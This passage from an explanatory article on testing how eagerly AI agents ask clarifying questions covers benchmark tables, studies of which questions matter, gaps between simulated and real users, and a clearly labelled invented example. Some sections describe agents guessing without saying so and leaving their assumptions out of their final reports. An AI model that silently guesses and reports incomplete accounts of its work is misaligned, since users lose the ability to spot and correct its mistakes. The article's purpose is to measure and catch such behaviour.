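| Gemini 3 Flash | Strong | 85% | 75% | 63% | 1.90 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 87% | 43% | 37% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mild | 81% | 58% | 48% | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strong | 88% | 67% | 58% | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76% | 79% | 59% | 1.73 | 0.01 |
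| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mild | 66% | 88% | 56% | 1.79 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong | 56% | 93% | 51% | 1.77 | −0.65 |

The instructions helped the two models that stopped too rarely, but lowered the paired score of Opus 4.7, which already stopped often. Yet Opus 4.7 came closest to how a good setting should behave, since its d′ hardly moved while c fell steadily. A user who wants more questions may accept the lower paired score. The other two models' judgement improved under the strong instruction, but the improvement may not carry over to new tasks, because the researchers wrote that instruction to match the kinds of trouble in the benchmark.

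Small differences between levels may be chance. Even with 263 pairs, the paired score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. When the researchers ran the tasks three times, GPT-5.5's outcomes varied on 16 percent of the tasks that called for stopping, and Kimi K2.5's varied on 37 percent. The software around the model also affects the results. Opus 4.7 stopped correctly 79 percent of the time in Anthropic's own kit and 92 percent in OpenClaw, although the two runs reached the model through different services.

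### Gaps that look important but change nothing

Some missing details sound serious but don't affect what the agent should do. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks, such as delivery routes and nurse rosters, to test whether agents can recognize such details. The agent gets a request and some out-of-date records, and can question a person who has the current facts. Optimization software calculates which of those facts change the best plan.

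The software gives every possible plan a loss, from 0 for the best plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out or that costs at least twice as much as the best. It calculates this loss once with the fact and once without it, and looks for the plan that does best in its worse case:

value of a fact = the smallest, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

A question has a value of 0 if the same plan is best whatever the answer. In a task about blending candy, a rise in the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so asking about that price has no value. The price of maltose does change the best recipe, so asking about it has value. Because this measure is based on the worst case, it requires no probabilities, but it also gives an unlikely fact as much weight as a likely one. A developer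 testing an eagerness setting should weight each loss by how likely it is.

Most facts that mattered had a look-alike that didn't. For example, one vehicle's early return time changes the routes, while another's does not. Before submitting their first plans, the three models that asked regularly uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the look-alikes. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost nothing. On the 17 largest tasks for which the software could prove the best plan, the preference for facts that mattered disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task on these, but uncovered 37 percent of the facts that mattered and 39 percent of the look-alikes. So an agent can ask many specific, sensible-sounding questions and still choose them little better than chance.

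Without this information, the four models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58 to 98 percent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 percent when they had every fact from the start.

Most developers can't calculate the best result of an office task, but they can run the task once with each possible answer. If the results are equivalent, the detail is a look-alike, and a question about it counts as needless.

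### Mark the first result and look for lucky guesses

When a user rejects a plan, the agent learns that something is missing, so its later attempts show how well it recovers more than how well it asks. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash started with average losses between 0.60 and 0.82, but after up to two revisions all three were between 0.42 and 0.45. GLM-5.3 Flash asked 0.6 questions per task and still cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62. Scoring only the final plans would have hidden most of the difference in how the models asked.

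Even a correct first result can be a lucky guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use views of the user's surroundings to do tasks in a web browser. It reviewed 78 successful runs on tasks that called for clarification. In 69 runs, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose one. The user's answer had settled which item was right in only 3 runs. A success rate would count all 69 as successes, but the log shows that the agent guessed without saying so, and some of those guesses would probably be wrong for a different user.

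An agent may ask a good question but use the answer poorly. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) scores the two separately. Both scores are shares of the times the agent stopped to ask. The first counts the times it asked the right question, and the second counts only those after which it also completed that part of the task. If the first is high and the second is low, changing the eagerness level won't help much.

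### What simulated users leave out

Most experiments on clarifying questions use simulated users, who tend to be easier to work with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users in the role of the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. The simulated users put more details in each message and complained less. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that changing the model behind the simulated user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. This change could easily exceed the difference between two eagerness levels, so a developer should test every level with the same simulated user.

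People also correct mistakes less helpfully than an ordinary simulated user does. Tang and colleagues recorded 19 people in 79 sessions of Ask2Decide. After a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43 percent of their replies, often saying little more than that the plan was wrong. The simulated user left it out 7 percent of the time.

This difference matters most at high eagerness, where the agent proceeds on an assumption and relies on the user to correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an agent that asked less when a simulated user could correct it. With people, that agent might need more rounds of correction or might not recover at all. The difference is less likely to affect the findings on which questions help, because people in Ask2Decide revealed about as many facts per reply as the simulated user did.

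The effect on overall scores was smaller than you might expect from the gap between 43 and 7 percent. With people, 32.9 percent of first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 48.5 percent with the ordinary simulated user. For final plans, the figures were 7.6 and 6.1 percent. Simulated users therefore don't make every result look better. A comparison between two levels is more trustworthy than either level's success rate, but a small difference between levels could still change with real users.

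A developer can make the simulated user more realistic by matching how often people give each kind of reply. Tang and colleagues used software to choose whether each reply would correct the agent, give a hint or only reject the plan, at the rates they had recorded. A language model then wrote the reply. The new simulated user left out the correcting fact 48 percent of the time, and its replies were about twice as close to people's across 11 measures. Just telling a model to act more like a person may not work. When Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their findings, the simulated user's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

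Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users and then having people do a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each area. For an eagerness setting, the main check is whether the levels keep the same order when people replace the simulated users. People should also judge the results, because automatic marking can be badly wrong. In the customer-service tests, people judged that 71 percent of the conversations marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33 percent of those marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded.

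Tests with people can also show whether clarifying questions make them check results less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who answered clarifying questions were more satisfied with the assistant, but they spent less time checking its responses and were more likely to accept wrong ones unchanged. A developer can plant a few errors in the results and count how many of them people catch at each level. If people catch fewer at low eagerness, the extra questions have a drawback beyond the time it takes to answer them.

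### An invented example with three levels

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two agents each attempt 72 tasks, of which 36 are complete and 36 have one missing detail. A wrong guess loses 4 minutes in 12 of the incomplete tasks, 12 minutes in another 12, and 40 minutes in the last 12, where the agent would move files to permanent storage. The agents guess right 75 percent of the time, and an answer to a clarifying question always removes the doubt, so it saves an average of 1, 3 or 10 minutes, depending on the group.

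A question takes the user 0.5 minutes at low eagerness, 2 at medium and 8 at high. The agent should therefore ask about every gap at low, skip the 4-minute gaps at medium, and ask only about permanent moves at high. Agent A does this. Agent B asks the same number of questions but picks which gaps to skip at random, so at high eagerness it asks about 4 gaps of each kind. Both agents also ask 12 needless questions on complete tasks at low, 8 at medium and 4 at high.

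| | Low, A and B | Medium, A | Medium, B | High, A | High, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 48 | 32 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Relevance | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Coverage | 100% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Success | 100% | 96% | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Permanent moves it asked about | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Minutes spent on questions | 24 | 64 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
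| Minutes lost to errors | 0 | 12 | 56 | 48 | 112 |
| Total minutes | 24 | 76 | 120 | 176 | 240 |

Both agents have the same relevance, coverage, success and Ask-F1 scores. Ask-F1 falls from 86 percent at low eagerness to 71 at medium and 46 at high, even though Agent A does exactly what the user asked for. At medium, each agent makes three wrong guesses. Agent A loses 4 minutes on each, while Agent B loses 4, 12 and 40. Only the total time lost and the separate count of permanent moves differ between the agents.

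The totals rise from left to right because each question takes longer, so they aren't evidence that high eagerness works badly. A fairer check compares all three behaviours at the same time per question, which requires no new runs. At 2 minutes per question, Agent A would lose 96 minutes with its low-eagerness behaviour, 76 with its medium and 80 with its high, so medium is best. Agent B would lose 96, 120 and 144 minutes, so a user who chose medium would have been better off with low.

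An agent that never asked questions would lose 168 minutes to errors at every level. That is far worse than Agent A's total at low and medium, but slightly better than its 176 minutes at high. Agent A's questions about permanent moves are still worthwhile at high, because they take 96 minutes and save 120. But its four needless questions take another 32 minutes, which is more than the 24 minutes gained. The developer should remove these needless questions before offering an even higher level.

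### Warning signs

| Warning sign | How it shows up in the test | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| No change between levels | The agent asks about the same gaps at every level | Check that the instruction reaches the model and that reasoning is on, then enforce the level outside the prompt or train the model |
| Change in the wrong direction | The agent asks more as eagerness rises | Reword the level, and look for conflicting instructions in project files |
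| Loss of high-stakes questions | Coverage of permanent actions falls as eagerness rises, even if the total number of questions looks right | Cap the assumed cost of a question before permanent actions, or add a fixed rule |
| Unreported assumptions | The agent guesses more often but reports no more assumptions | Require a specific note for each guess, and mark a run without one as a failure |

Totals can hide a change in the wrong direction if the agent drops a useful question on one task and adds a needless one on another. So the developer should also compare levels task by task, as Berant and colleagues did for individual queries.

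The easiest way to find unreported assumptions is to compare each guess in the log with the agent's final message. At high eagerness, Agent A guesses on 24 tasks, so its reports should state 24 specific assumptions. If only 15 appear, users have no easy way to spot a mistake in the other nine.
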